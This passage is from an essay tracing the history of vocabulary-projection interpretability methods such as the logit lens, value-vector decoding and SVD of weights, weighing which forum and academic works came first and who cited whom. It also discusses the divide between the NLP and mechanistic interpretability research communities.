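Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, combined the work on value vectors with the work on small attention-only models, and explicitly presented their own work as an extension of both. They proposed ways to read all the weight matrices in a full-sized model, mainly the 24-layer GPT-2, as lists of words.

For weights that write to the residual stream, such as value vectors, the method was the existing one. The new problem was how to treat weights that read from it. Each neuron has a key vector k in the first feed-forward matrix, and it fires according to the product x·k. Dar and colleagues wanted to express this as a product of two lists of word scores. The list for x is Ex. To get a list for k that gives the right answer, one needs a matrix that turns word scores back into vectors. The standard choice is the pseudo-inverse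 E⁺, which satisfies E⁺E = I, so that

x·k = (Ex)·((E⁺)ᵀk)

In the three-word example, suppose a key k is (−1, 2), so that x·k = 0. The pseudo-inverse gives the key the scores −4/3, 5/3 and −1/3. Multiplying these by x's scores of 2, 1 and −3 and adding the results gives 0, which is correct. Using the transpose of E in place of E⁺ is, strictly speaking, wrong, because the key's list becomes Ek, or −1, 2 and −1, and the product is 3 instead of 0.

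Dar and colleagues used the transpose anyway, because people read only the top few of the 50,000 scores in a list, and an exact inverse can spread the important information over thousands of small entries. They tested this by drawing 300 random vectors, keeping only the 1,000 highest-scoring words in each list, and measuring how closely the products of the shortened lists followed the true products. The pseudo-inverse scored 0.10 and the transpose 0.83, though the pseudo-inverse scored higher when the lists were much longer. A key's word list is therefore an approximation that works for human readers, whereas a value vector's list follows directly from the linear equation.

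Many of the paper's examples are striking. In the word-pair tables for GPT-2, one head in layer 21 links "Hug" with "Hughes", one in layer 19 links "G" with "vernment", and one in layer 20 links "on" with "behalf". But Dar and colleagues picked these heads by hand from 384. Their example neurons come from the roughly 5% whose key and value lists share at least 15% of their top 100 words. They also compared keys and values more broadly and found that a neuron's two lists overlap far more than lists from mismatched neurons.

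They also fine-tuned the top three layers of a 12-layer GPT-2 to classify IMDB movie reviews as positive or negative, then decoded the changes in the weights. The lists often contained words like "masterpiece" and "incompetence". This worked for the feed-forward keys and most of the attention weights, but not for the value vectors or the attention output matrix. That is odd, because the linear derivation gives the strongest reason to expect readable lists from these weights, which add to the residual stream.

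Dar and colleagues also tried to move information between two models through their shared vocabulary, which they call stitching. They took hidden states from the 24-layer GPT-2, converted them to word scores, converted those into the smaller model's vectors, and fed them to its three retrained layers. They used the pseudo-inverse because no person had to read the word scores. In three of 11 runs, the combined model classified about 70% of the IMDB reviews correctly with no further training. Guessing would get 50%, which the other eight runs did not clearly beat. The word space evidently carries some usable information from one model to another, but not reliably.

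### Singular vectors on LessWrong

In May 2021, nostalgebraist added a link to a new notebook to the forum post *interpreting GPT*. Among other things, the notebook applied the lens separately to the outputs of each layer's attention and feed-forward parts. These outputs are activations, not weights. Geva and colleagues had decoded the feed-forward part's output five months earlier.

Millidge and Black's November 2022 post did decode weights. They worked at Conjecture, an AI safety company, and mostly used the 24-layer GPT-2. The post describes the logit lens and then a recent paper on projecting weight matrices into words, which from the description is Dar and colleagues'. Millidge and Black tried that paper's code and judged its headline results "quite cherrypicked", because most neurons they looked at mixed unrelated words. This criticism is fair to that paper, given how Dar and colleagues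 selected their examples, but less fair to the 2022 paper on value vectors, which used a random sample.

Their alternative was to decode the directions in which a whole matrix acts most strongly. A singular value decomposition (SVD) rewrites any matrix M as an ordered sum

M = s₁·u₁·w₁ᵀ + s₂·u₂·w₂ᵀ + …

in which the vectors u are perpendicular to one another, as are the vectors w, and the numbers s run from largest to smallest. For each term, the matrix measures how far its input points along w, multiplies by s and writes the result along u. Millidge and Black took whichever set of vectors had the same length as the residual stream and projected each one into the vocabulary.

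For the second feed-forward matrix, this is simply related to the academic method. The matrix's columns are the value vectors, so each u is a weighted sum of value vectors, and by linearity its word scores are the same weighted sum of theirs. Suppose a layer has two neurons with value vectors (−1, 2) and (−2, 1). In the three-word vocabulary, the first gives "tea", "dog" and "run" the scores −1, 2 and −1, and the second gives them −2, 1 and 1. The strongest singular direction is proportional to the sum of the two vectors, which has scores of −3, 3 and 0. It therefore contrasts "dog" with "tea" more cleanly than either neuron's own list, where "run" also has a nonzero score.

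The lists in the post were often easy to interpret. In one attention head in layer 22, successive directions dealt with writing, recordings, journals and social media. Another head had a direction with "fire" at one end and "ice" at the other. An SVD fixes each direction only up to its sign, so both ends of a list are worth reading. The first direction usually just separated common tokens from rare ones. Random matrices gave no recognizable themes.

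To get beyond examples, Millidge and Black labeled 960 directions in the first feed-forward matrices by hand, which took about six hours. They counted a direction as interpretable if around 70% to 80% of its top tokens fitted one theme. The interpretable share rose with depth. They then had GPT-3 label the first 30 directions in each feed-forward matrix of three sizes of GPT-2, and the share went from about 40–50% in early layers to 80–90% in later ones. They warned that GPT-3 tended to invent themes, and that a second check by the model only partly corrected this. Geva and colleagues' 37% is a share of words that fitted a pattern, while Millidge and Black's 80% is a share of whole directions, so the two figures don't show that singular vectors are twice as readable as neurons.

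Like Geva and colleagues, they edited the model. Removing a direction only requires subtracting its term, s·u·wᵀ, from the matrix. After a prompt that called for the word "fire", removing the "fire" direction lowered that word's probability much more than removing other directions did, and removing the "ice" direction raised it. But a single edit rarely changed what the model did overall, apparently because many layers do similar work. The method also failed on W_QK.

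Readers of the post raised several objections and supplied some of its academic background. One pointed out that when two singular values are nearly equal, the corresponding directions are not well defined, because any rotation of the pair is just as valid. Millidge replied that the values were reasonably well spaced, but the problem has not gone away entirely. TransformerLens, a software library for inspecting language models, includes a tool for this method, and the tool's documentation page, *transformer_lens.SVDInterpreter*, warns that numerical instability can give different results on different devices.

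Another reader asked whether using SVD on neural networks was new. One of the authors replied that it was not, but that earlier work had mostly needed input data to interpret the directions, while this method used the vocabulary. Davis Brown commented that he and his colleagues had already decomposed the weights of image-recognition networks and had also found the top direction harder to interpret. In one such network, it responded to something like fur or hair, which appears in many classes of image.

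Another commenter compared the post with latent semantic analysis, an old method for document search that applies SVD to a table of how often each word occurs in each document. It also produces groups of related words, without a language model. Readable directions may therefore reflect which words tend to occur together, and are not by themselves evidence of sophisticated processing. The "fire" edit somewhat reduces this worry, because it changed the model's predictions in the expected way.

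### Which results are the same

The academic papers and the forum post both apply vocabulary projection to value vectors. The academic work clearly came first, and Millidge and Black credited the operation to others, so academics did not rediscover a forum result in this case.

Elhage and colleagues and, later, Dar and colleagues both made word-pair tables for attention heads. Here too, the later group described its work as an extension of the earlier paper. The main difference is that a head in a one-layer model receives plain token embeddings, so its table describes exactly what it does with each token, while a head in layer 21 of GPT-2 receives hidden states that 20 layers have already altered, so its table is only a guide.

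The forum post contributed the combination of SVD with vocabulary projection. Each SVD direction is a mixture of value vectors that can't be found by reading neurons one at a time, so the post does more than restate the earlier papers.

Academic papers have since taken up the same decomposition. *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* (2026) applies it to feed-forward matrices and proposes it as a way to interpret a model without extra training. This is the closest case to a forum-first result in the work on weights, since the post had decomposed the same matrices more than three years earlier. Whether it counts as a rediscovery depends on whether the paper's authors knew of the post. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) instead builds on several studies that had already found meaningful singular vectors in attention matrices, and tries to explain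 when and why they occur.

### Value vectors beside sparse autoencoders

Since 2023, much interpretability research has used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that learn to rebuild a model's activations from a large set of directions, using only a few at a time. Researchers hope that each learned direction, or feature, will represent one concept, even where a single neuron mixes several. In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) tested whether the extra training helps. They treated each neuron as a feature, with its value vector as the feature's direction, and compared these features with those from sparse autoencoders and from transcoders, which learn to imitate a whole feed-forward layer.

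The methods scored fairly similarly on a standard set of benchmarks. In one benchmark, a language model summarizes what makes a feature active and then predicts the feature's activity on new text. In a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, the autoencoder scored 0.782 and the plain neurons 0.710. Keeping only the ten most active neurons for each token raised the neurons' score to 0.772. But neurons in a randomly initialized model scored 0.679, so this benchmark barely distinguishes a trained network from an untrained one. The autoencoder was better at separating concepts that tend to occur together, such as gender and profession, while the neurons were less likely to split one simple concept across several features.

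One author also judged 50 features from each method without knowing which method they came from. A recognizable pattern appeared in 14 of the neurons, 15 of the autoencoder features and 27 of the transcoder features, though most of the transcoder's patterns were superficial, such as a particular word or punctuation mark. The samples are small and there was only one judge, but "nearly as interpretable" here means that most of the neurons and most of the autoencoder features were uninterpretable, which fits Millidge and Black's complaint about neurons.

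Ye and colleagues judged features by the texts that activated them, without using vocabulary projection, so their results support treating neurons and their value vectors as a serious baseline but don't show whether the word lists are accurate. A neuron could respond to a clear topic and still have a jumbled list, or the reverse. The strongest direct evidence for the lists is still the 2022 editing experiments, in which changing a few chosen vectors moved GPT-2's output in the direction their words suggested.

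## What the dates, references and revisions show about who knew what

Section 5.2 of the December 2020 paper by Geva and colleagues is the strongest candidate for an independent rediscovery. It repeats a finding nostalgebraist had posted on LessWrong about four months earlier, and the authors probably didn't know about the post. The academic papers from 2022 are much weaker candidates, because by then members of the same research group were citing the post or a paper that describes it.

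The table applies the tests of priority, sameness and ignorance to seven pairs of works. The last column gives the confidence in each verdict.

| Earlier work | Later work | Same operation | Same finding | Does the later work cite the earlier? | Verdict | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kao and colleagues, Jan. 2020 | *interpreting GPT*, Aug. 2020 | Broadly | No | No, but a commenter added the reference | The forum rediscovered an academic operation | Fairly high |
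| Kao and colleagues, Jan. 2020 | Geva and colleagues, Dec. 2020 | Broadly | No | No | Academics rediscovered an academic operation | Moderate |
| *interpreting GPT*, Aug. 2020 | Geva and colleagues, Dec. 2020 | Nearly identical | Yes | No | Independent rediscovery of a forum-first finding | Moderate |
| *interpreting GPT*, Aug. 2020 | Elhage and colleagues, Dec. 2021 | Extended to weights | No | Yes | Knowing extension | High |
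| *interpreting GPT*, Aug. 2020 | Dar and colleagues, Sept. 2022 | Extended to weights | No | Yes, in a footnote about something else | Not independent, incomplete credit | High |
| *interpreting GPT*, Aug. 2020 | Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, Oct. 2022 revision | Yes | In part | No | Missing citation, not a rediscovery | Fairly high |
| Dar and colleagues, Sept. 2022 | Millidge and Black, Nov. 2022 | Yes, on singular vectors | In part | Yes | Knowing extension | High |

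### Which version came first

Kao and colleagues' paper depends on decoding every layer of BERT. They tried duplicating layers because the output head could read all of them, so a January 2020 version very likely included that observation. Their reference list contains nothing later than 2019, which fits the date.

nostalgebraist has changed the forum post since August 2020 but labeled the additions. The plots of GPT-2's intermediate guesses are not among them, so they presumably belong to the original. The post was certainly public by September 12, 2020, when another LessWrong post linked to it.

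The first version of the paper by Geva and colleagues already contains all of section 5.2, including the formula for decoding the residual stream and the count of how often a prediction is in place early, so they did not add the section in response to reviewers or readers. The forum post therefore has priority over their paper for the finding that a next-token model's guess forms gradually, but not over Kao and colleagues for applying a model's output layer to its earlier layers.

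### Whether nostalgebraist knew of the BERT paper

The rest of *interpreting GPT* supports nostalgebraist's opening statement that the observation had not turned up elsewhere. Much of the discussion is about why GPT-2's layers stop resembling the input so abruptly. Kao and colleagues had reported nearly the opposite for BERT, whose output head could recover most of the input from the middle layers. Anyone who knew that result would have had good reason to mention it, but nostalgebraist doesn't.

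Readers supplied some of the missing academic background. One noted that models trained to fill gaps tend to lose information about the input token and then recover it, and linked to a blog post about this pattern, which Voita and colleagues had reported in 2019. Another linked to other visualizations of a model's layers. Someone else asked whether the observations were already known and thought there was "a paper in here" if they weren't.

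The commenter who eventually found the BERT paper asked people to cite it alongside the post. nostalgebraist credited two other readers in an edit but never added Kao and colleagues to the post itself. The post is therefore also missing a citation, and ignorance of the paper explains the omission only before the comment.

### What Geva and colleagues could have known in 2020

The first version of the paper by Geva and colleagues lists 21 references, which include neither the forum post nor the paper by Kao and colleagues. The list does include a preprint and a university technical report, so the authors did not restrict themselves to refereed work. They also cited the proceedings versions of several papers from conferences held in November and December 2020, so they were still working on the list after the forum post appeared. A 2021 revision added more references, including another preprint,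 but not the post. The paper went through peer review and appeared at EMNLP that year, still without citing the post.

The absence of a citation does not by itself say much about whether the authors knew of the post. Let k be the probability that they knew of it, judged before looking at the reference list, and q the probability that authors who knew of it would leave it out anyway. Authors who don't know about a post always leave it out, so

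P(did not know | no citation) = (1 − k) / ((1 − k) + k·q)

If k is 20% and q is 50%, this gives 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1), or about 89%. In this illustration, the missing citation raises the probability that the authors didn't know of the post by only nine percentage points, from 80%. The result depends mostly on k, so evidence about how likely the authors were to have come across the post matters more than the reference list does.

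The best such evidence is that Geva and colleagues, in their discussion, leave open whether the representation changes from layer to layer and, if so, how and why. They suggest that the interaction between attention and feed-forward layers might be responsible for any change. They also found it "non-trivial" that some middle layers seemed to share the upper layers' embedding space.

nostalgebraist had already addressed this problem with the example of rotated layers and the argument from residual connections and weight decay. Geva and colleagues do make a related point, that a model which only added up vectors would more naturally use a single space throughout. But they mention neither weight decay nor the example of rotated layers. If they had read the post, they would have had a ready-made hypothesis to discuss, and using it without credit would have been easy. It seems more likely that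 they hadn't read it.

"Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" also reached the readout by a different route from nostalgebraist's post. The paper starts from earlier work that compared feed-forward layers to a memory, in which each key recognizes a pattern and each value holds the associated content. It first decodes the individual value vectors to see what they hold. To compare these with the output of a whole layer, it defines a general function that returns the top word for any vector. It applies this function to the residual stream only in its last experiment. nostalgebraist started from the fact that GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed its input and to produce its output, and asked what would happen if one applied that matrix in between. The paper's order makes sense without any borrowing from the post, though someone who had borrowed the idea could still have written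 it this way.

Both works also responded to the same gap in the literature. Nostalgebraist wrote that research on the inside of transformers had concentrated on what attention looks at, and Geva and colleagues observe that most studies had focused on attention and neglected the feed-forward layers. People who see the same gap and have the same unembedding matrix available may well try the same thing.

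Both works describe the model as "refining" its prediction from layer to layer, but this shared vocabulary is weak evidence of contact. nostalgebraist connected the idea to *Universal Transformers*, an earlier academic paper that presents a transformer as repeatedly improving a guess. Geva and colleagues could have picked up the word from that paper or from general use. They never use the phrase "logit lens", which would have been much stronger evidence.

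The post had not spread far on the forum by the end of 2020. The list of later posts and comments that link to it includes only one from that year, dated September 12. The list doesn't cover conversations, social media or links on other sites, so researchers in Tel Aviv could still have heard of the post. But having only one link makes a low value of k more reasonable for December 2020 than for any later date.

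Some of the work on the paper may also predate the post. Geva and colleagues ran the model over every sentence in a training set of over 100 million tokens to find the texts that activated each neuron most. Graduate students then read 4,000 of these texts, 25 for each of 160 neurons. All this could have been done in the four months between August and December, but it could easily have begun earlier. If section 5.2 was also finished or well under way by August, the overlap is a simultaneous discovery rather than a rediscovery. But the analysis in that section is much quicker to run than the annotation, and may have been added late.

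The paper does not describe how the idea arose. A dated draft, or one of the four authors' recollections of when they first decoded the residual stream, would be better evidence than these inferences. Without either, independent rediscovery is the most likely explanation, mainly because of the open question in the paper's discussion and how little the post had circulated.

### Forum readers notice the overlap in May 2021

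LessWrong readers made the connection about five months after the paper came out. On May 17, 2021, a user posted a link to a new academic paper about "knowledge neurons", neurons in BERT that appear to help the model recall a particular fact, such as that Baku is the capital of Azerbaijan. The researchers had changed what BERT predicted by editing the value vectors of a few such neurons, adding the embedding of the answer they wanted and subtracting the embedding of the old one.

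This is vocabulary projection in reverse, because the researchers use the embeddings to choose which words a value vector promotes. The earlier example model had the embeddings (1, 0) for "tea", (0, 1) for "dog" and (−1, −1) for "run". Replacing "tea" with "dog" means adding (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1) to a value vector. When that neuron fires with strength m, the edit raises the score of "dog" by m, lowers the score of "tea" by m and leaves "run" unchanged. In BERT this is only approximate, because the output head is not linear and the change also affects later layers.

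The user who shared the paper thought it supported a view of feed-forward layers as a store of facts written in the language of the embedding matrix. In the post, the user added that the logit lens "independently suggested" the same view, and cited the paper by Geva and colleagues for the idea that these layers act as a memory.

Another reader was more skeptical about the experiment. They argued that adding the difference between two word embeddings at almost any layer should push the model, at least crudely, toward one word and away from the other, so the edit might work even on a neuron that had nothing to do with storing the fact. This is a strong objection. It relies on vectors from different layers of a transformer being roughly comparable with the word embeddings, which is also what makes the logit lens possible. The reader also complained that the researchers seemed to show only three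 examples of successful replacement, with no test of how often it worked.

Two days after the link went up, a third reader recommended Geva and colleagues' paper as the more convincing of the two academic works. This reader found it "very intriguing" that one could decode the value vectors with the embedding matrix "a la Logit Lens". The comment is one of those that link back to *interpreting GPT*.

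By May 2021, at least one person on the forum had read both works and recognized the shared operation. The comment was about value vectors, which Geva and colleagues had decoded and nostalgebraist had not. The commenter didn't mention section 5.2, where the overlap is greatest, or complain about credit. EMNLP had not yet published the paper, so the authors could still have added a citation if somebody had told them. The 2021 revision doesn't include one, so either nobody told them or they decided against it.

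### The post enters the academic literature

Elhage and colleagues clearly acknowledged the post in December 2021. Their review of related work has a section called "The Logit Lens", which attributes the method to "the LessWrong user Nostalgebraist" and explains it in a sentence. They also wrote that many of their mathematical observations were not new, and that even where they knew of no earlier paper, they assumed other researchers had already noticed the same things. They have since added material to the page, but in separate, labeled sections.

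A researcher who never visited LessWrong could now learn about the logit lens from a paper that academics were reading and citing. The post could have reached Geva and colleagues this way in 2022, but this route cannot explain anything in their 2020 paper, which came out a year earlier.

Dar and colleagues cited the post in the first version of their paper, in September 2022, so they did not add the citation at a reviewer's request. Two of the four authors, Mor Geva and Jonathan Berant, had also written the 2020 paper. The citation is in a footnote to a sentence crediting Elhage and colleagues with viewing the transformer as a residual stream. In it, they wrote only that "earlier mentions include nostalgebraist".

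Dar and colleagues' footnote about the residual stream credits nostalgebraist for the wrong thing. The post mentions residual connections mainly to explain why the readout works. Its main contribution was to decode the hidden states at every layer and show how the prediction develops. Dar and colleagues describe the same operation a few sentences later, as "an exciting consequence" of the residual stream view, but credit it to Geva and colleagues' 2022 work. They credit Elhage and colleagues and Geva and colleagues with the observation that the last layers often barely change the prediction. A late revision of the paper keeps the footnote, which is still about the residual stream.

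The footnote's wording suggests that the authors may have learned about the post from Elhage and colleagues, who introduced it as work on "the same linear structure of the residual stream". The footnote credits the post with something closer to that description than to the post's own summary. But in the same paragraph, Elhage and colleagues also say that the logit lens applies the unembedding matrix to earlier stages of the stream. The authors could therefore have cited nostalgebraist for the readout whether they read the post or only that paragraph.

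In October 2022, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues revised their paper on value vectors and still did not cite the post. They treated the readout as a continuation of the 2020 paper, which they also cited for the observation that a model often holds its final prediction before the last layer. In an appendix, they measured this in GPT-2 on 10,000 examples from Wikipedia and found that the model reached its final top word before the last layer in about two-thirds of them. nostalgebraist had plotted the same tendency in the same family of models two years earlier.

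Ignorance is a less likely explanation for this omission than for the one in 2020. Geva had co-written the paper with the footnote a month before. The revised paper's acknowledgments thank Berant, who also co-wrote that earlier paper, for feedback, and its reference list includes Elhage and colleagues. With a 95% prior probability that somebody involved knew of the post and, again, a 50% chance of omitting it, the formula gives only about a 10% probability that nobody knew, whereas the same omission in 2020 suggested that nobody did.

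This doesn't show that the authors hid anything. One co-author can add a footnote without the others reading the source. A group that had worked out the readout for itself in 2020 would naturally cite its own paper as the origin, and might see no reason to replace that citation after learning of the post. The evidence fits a group that found the readout independently and later gave incomplete credit. The footnote in the September paper shows that some members of the group were willing to cite a forum post, but the October revision shows that they did not always do so when it was relevant, which limits what the footnote can prove about 2020.

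Millidge and Black's November 2022 post on singular vectors is the clearest example of forum writers knowingly building on both lines of work.

### How later papers rewrote the history

Later authors mostly call all of this work the logit lens, the name nostalgebraist invented. Belrose and colleagues, in their 2023 paper on the tuned lens, describe Geva, Dar and their colleagues as users of the logit lens. This describes the operation fairly, but a reader would naturally conclude that both groups took the technique from the forum. That is reasonable for Dar and colleagues, who cited the post, but misleading for the 2020 work by Geva and colleagues, who had probably found the technique themselves.

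Surveys make a different error when they call the logit lens post the first work of its kind, as Rai and colleagues do, and omit the BERT paper by Kao and colleagues. Part of the reason may be that Kao and colleagues didn't give their operation a catchy name and presented it mainly as a reason to duplicate layers. Someone searching for the history of the logit lens will find the post immediately but could easily miss the BERT paper.

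Researchers close to the forum were selective too. In February 2023, Chris Olah added a summary of follow-up research to the page he had written with Elhage and colleagues. In discussing feed-forward layers, he mentioned the singular-vector post by Millidge and his co-author but not the papers by Geva or Dar, who had decoded the same layers and whose method the post partly relied on. The summary was brief and covered only a few topics, so the omission may mean little. But a reader who relied on it would have traced the forum's work on weights back to Elhage and colleagues and missed the academic papers in between.

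## What participants say about the separation between the communities

Researchers from both communities say the two groups studied the same language models but seldom read each other's work. Their accounts fit 2021 to 2023 best. They explain less about 2020, because the mechanistic interpretability community had barely started on language models when nostalgebraist and Geva and colleagues found the same readout within months of each other.

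### From computer vision to language

Saphra and Wiegreffe, whose 2024 history is the most detailed of these accounts, call the split a historical accident. NLP researchers were publishing studies of what neural networks learn about grammar by 2016. The BlackboxNLP workshop began in 2018 and soon became one of the most popular at any ACL conference. In 2020, ACL gave interpretability its own track at the main conference. So when *interpreting GPT* appeared, academics in this area already had venues, standard methods and long-running arguments, such as whether finding a piece of information in a hidden state shows that the model uses it.

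Mechanistic interpretability began with image classifiers. Chris Olah coined the term for a series of posts that he and other OpenAI researchers published on the website Distill between March 2020 and April 2021. He later said he wanted to distinguish the work from saliency methods, which highlight the pixels that matter most to a classifier's answer. Those methods dominated computer vision at the time, though doubts about them were growing. Saphra and Wiegreffe accept that tracing how individual neurons connect was novel and important in computer vision.

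Some of these researchers then moved to Anthropic and turned to language models in 2021, starting with the paper by Elhage and colleagues. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that the work stopped being novel at this point, because NLP researchers had been studying neurons, attention heads and layers for years, and the newcomers' goals and methods directly continued that field. The newcomers did bring a different culture. Many came from outside NLP, or from outside machine learning, because they had been persuaded that language models posed an existential risk and that understanding them could reduce it.

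Machine learning researchers paid little attention to language research. Saphra had earlier found that over three times as many papers in the 2020 proceedings of ICML, a leading machine learning conference, cited the computer vision conference CVPR as cited any ACL conference. This lack of attention is part of why someone could follow general machine learning closely and still know little about NLP interpretability, even though the field had its own conference track.

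The groups came into conflict in 2023, once the newcomers began publishing at academic conferences. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, complained on social media that one new paper failed to engage with about five years of relevant work. Other NLP researchers called particular results old, or joked that it was time to reinvent a standard method again. But mechanistic interpretability was also attracting students and money, and many NLP researchers started using the term for their own work. Saphra and Wiegreffe don't think sharing a label has fully united the two groups.

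### How much this history can establish

Saphra and Wiegreffe are participants in the history they describe. ACL's *BlackboxNLP* (2023), the proceedings of that year's workshop, lists both as program committee members. However, they discussed their paper with people on both sides, including Belinkov, Olah and Neel Nanda, a leading mechanistic interpretability researcher, any of whom could have objected to an obvious distortion.

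Much of Saphra and Wiegreffe's evidence for the clash between the communities consists of tweets, quoted with permission. The tweets show that several established NLP researchers felt ignored, but not how many others agreed. They date from 2023 and 2024, too late to show what anyone had read in 2020. In all of them, NLP researchers complain that newcomers overlooked academic work. The logit lens is the reverse case, because the forum post came first. On that, Saphra and Wiegreffe say only in general terms that many NLP researchers did not know the other community was growing.

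Sorting papers by their lead authors' backgrounds makes the communities look more separate than they were. A paper led by someone from the alignment community counts as mechanistic interpretability even if NLP researchers co-wrote it, so this rule hides collaborations, which a measure of the divide should count. It is also somewhat circular to sort people by their networks and then find that the networks differ. Jacob Andreas, an NLP researcher, suspected that "mechanistic" mostly described the authors' social network.

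nostalgebraist doesn't fit this history very well. The logit lens post came out in August 2020, while Olah's group was still working on images, and it was about a language model from the start. Saphra and Wiegreffe mention the lens in their account of NLP probing, as a method that reflects the model's own processing and that mechanistic interpretability researchers now use widely. In 2020, then, Geva and colleagues were not overlooking a rival field. They had probably missed one post on a website that few people in their position had any reason to check, which is a much more ordinary thing to happen.

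A survey of what members of each group were reading in those years would be better evidence than any of this. Saphra and Wiegreffe did something slightly similar when they presented the paper in November 2024, asking the audience to raise their hands if they identified with the NLP community, and then if they identified with the mechanistic one. Even an exact count would have described only the people in that room, four years after the events in question.

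Later retellings add little. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, tell much the same story and cite Saphra and Wiegreffe for it, so their survey is not independent confirmation. Their version differs slightly in describing AI safety as the common goal of both communities, whereas Saphra and Wiegreffe associate concern about catastrophic risk with many mechanistic interpretability researchers in particular. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka are also more optimistic about the outcome, concluding that the conflict led to a productive dialogue.

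### Why the groups stayed apart

ACL's preprint rule probably put off people who were used to publishing immediately, and Saphra and Wiegreffe cite it as one deterrent. ACL dropped the rule in January 2024, but that November Saphra and Wiegreffe reported that members of the mechanistic interpretability community still rarely attended ACL conferences or BlackboxNLP "despite outreach". Ten months is not long for habits to change, but the rule can't have been the only reason they stayed away, because these researchers did attend general machine learning conferences and set up their own workshops.

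The difficulty for academics was finding the forum work at all. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka ran into this when they searched research databases for their survey. For 2024, Web of Science listed 23 publications under "mechanistic interpretability" combined with "machine learning", compared with 960 under "interpretable machine learning". They point out that databases do not index blogs and forums, where much of the research appeared, and that many researchers on related topics do not use the term "mechanistic interpretability". A careful database search in late 2020 would therefore have missed nostalgebraist's post. An ordinary web search might have found it, but only with the right words, and someone who hadn't read the post would not have known to search for "logit lens".

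Some members of the alignment community also argued against publishing interpretability research, because they feared it would help developers build more capable and dangerous systems. Others wanted more contact with academics. This disagreement may explain why people shared some results only in private chats or at invitation-only workshops, but it is a poor explanation for results posted on LessWrong, which anyone can read.

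Money and training mattered more as the field grew. Saphra and Wiegreffe write that charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations where they do the most good, have given millions of dollars in grants for mechanistic interpretability. Since 2021, a program called MATS has brought in many researchers with no background in machine learning. At some elite universities, student societies discuss existential risk and interpretability over free meals. A newcomer could find a mentor and a grant this way without having a supervisor who knew the NLP literature.

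The reading material pointed newcomers back to the same sources. Saphra and Wiegreffe found that popular guides to mechanistic interpretability often start their coverage of language models in 2021 or 2022, leaving out most of the earlier NLP work. In *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer*, a long glossary for beginners, Nanda advises readers who can't find a term to try Google or search the Alignment Forum. The advice was sensible because the field's vocabulary came largely from the forum, but it would lead few readers to the ACL proceedings. As late as 2024, Bereska and Gavves's *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* described the existing introductions as scattered across blogs and lists.

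Conjecture's *Current themes in mechanistic interpretability research* (November 2022) summarizes discussions among researchers at Conjecture, Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and DeepMind, along with some independent researchers. None of the organizations it lists is a university. But Millidge and Black, who published their post on singular vectors that same month, had read and tested an academic paper that was only about two months old, so a group could talk mostly among its own members and still include people who followed NLP research.

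Only some of these causes existed in 2020. The preprint rule was already in place, and databases left out forum posts, as they still do. MATS and Anthropic's series of papers both started in 2021, and the arguments about publication that Saphra and Wiegreffe cite date from 2023. A large, well-funded parallel community may explain why academics and forum writers duplicated each other's work in 2022 or 2023, but it can't explain the overlap between nostalgebraist's post and section 5.2.

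### How forum researchers described the problem

Saphra and Wiegreffe report that Nanda's 2022 guide said mechanistic interpretability "feels distinct" in its culture, research taste and standards of evidence, without strictly defining it. This led to some strange classifications. One technique Nanda counted as mechanistic was activation patching, in which researchers copy an internal activation from one run of a model into another to see how the output changes. He credited it to a 2022 paper on editing facts in GPT models, but counted that paper as non-mechanistic.

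Nanda's description supports Saphra and Wiegreffe's claim that the boundary was social. It also suggests how researchers could miss work without dismissing it, since someone who judges a paper's relevance by whether it feels familiar will tend to pass over papers from an unfamiliar group.

In December 2023, the BlackboxNLP organizers invited mechanistic interpretability researchers to join a panel at the workshop in Singapore, where they discussed the divide. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, Nanda conceded there that his community's efforts to publish at peer-reviewed conferences had not extended to specialized NLP venues. That was a fair description of the community, though Nanda himself was an exception. The program lists a talk that morning on a paper by him, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg. The academic side was clearly open to the subject by then, as ACL listed mechanistic interpretability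 among the workshop's topics and one of the two invited talks had the term in its title.

In *EIS V Blind Spots in AI Safety Interpretability Research* (2023), posted on the forum that February, Stephen Casper gave a much harsher assessment. He described interpretability researchers in AI safety as a small group, held together by personal relationships and the Alignment Forum, that kept reinventing and renaming other people's work. Casper was familiar with both communities. Filan (2023), who interviewed him for a podcast about AI safety, introduced him as a PhD student at MIT who had once interned with Filan at Berkeley.

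Casper had often heard members of this group tell junior researchers to dive into projects instead of spending much time on the literature. He had also heard them refer, somewhat dismissively, to "traditional interpretability". These are one person's recollections, but he was describing his own colleagues and had discussed the post with Olah and Nanda, among others.

Casper supported his claims with a rough measure of how much research lay outside the group. In a survey he co-wrote, only one of 21 subsections was about circuits, the small subnetworks mechanistic interpretability researchers try to identify, and only four drew substantially on work from the AI safety community. These figures depend on how Casper and his co-authors divided the field, and they don't measure how much of the outside research anyone had missed.

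Casper did not think that every omission came from ignorance. He believed that Olah and his co-authors had known about the academic research on "entanglement", which overlaps with their own work on neurons that respond to several unrelated things, but had barely discussed it. In the comments, a reader suggested that causal scrubbing, a method for testing explanations of a network, might duplicate academic research by Atticus Geiger and others. One of the method's developers replied that they had known that research well, thought their own method was importantly different, and had forgotten to cite it, an omission that could have made the method look like a rediscovery to someone who read only the original post.

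Other readers disagreed about the criticism itself. Some agreed with it strongly, and one had seen the same insularity in research on how AI systems might learn human values. Another objected that Casper used "reinventing" for mere similarities between problems, and a third thought reinventing ideas was valuable in itself. In a later exchange Casper, posting as scasper, accepted that a new framing can be productive but maintained that in this case it had caused confusion and insularity. One commenter argued that groups in any field use different terms for related ideas, and that Casper needed to show that isolation in particular had caused harm. That is a reasonable demand, and his post only partly meets it, because the many parallels he documents don't show how much time anyone wasted.

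### People who worked on both sides

Mor Geva, the most important example for the logit lens, was the lead author of the 2020 paper that probably rediscovered nostalgebraist's finding. In July 2024, she and Nanda were among the six organizers of ICML's *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*. David Bau, whose laboratory at Northeastern University studies the inner workings of neural networks, gave the first talk.

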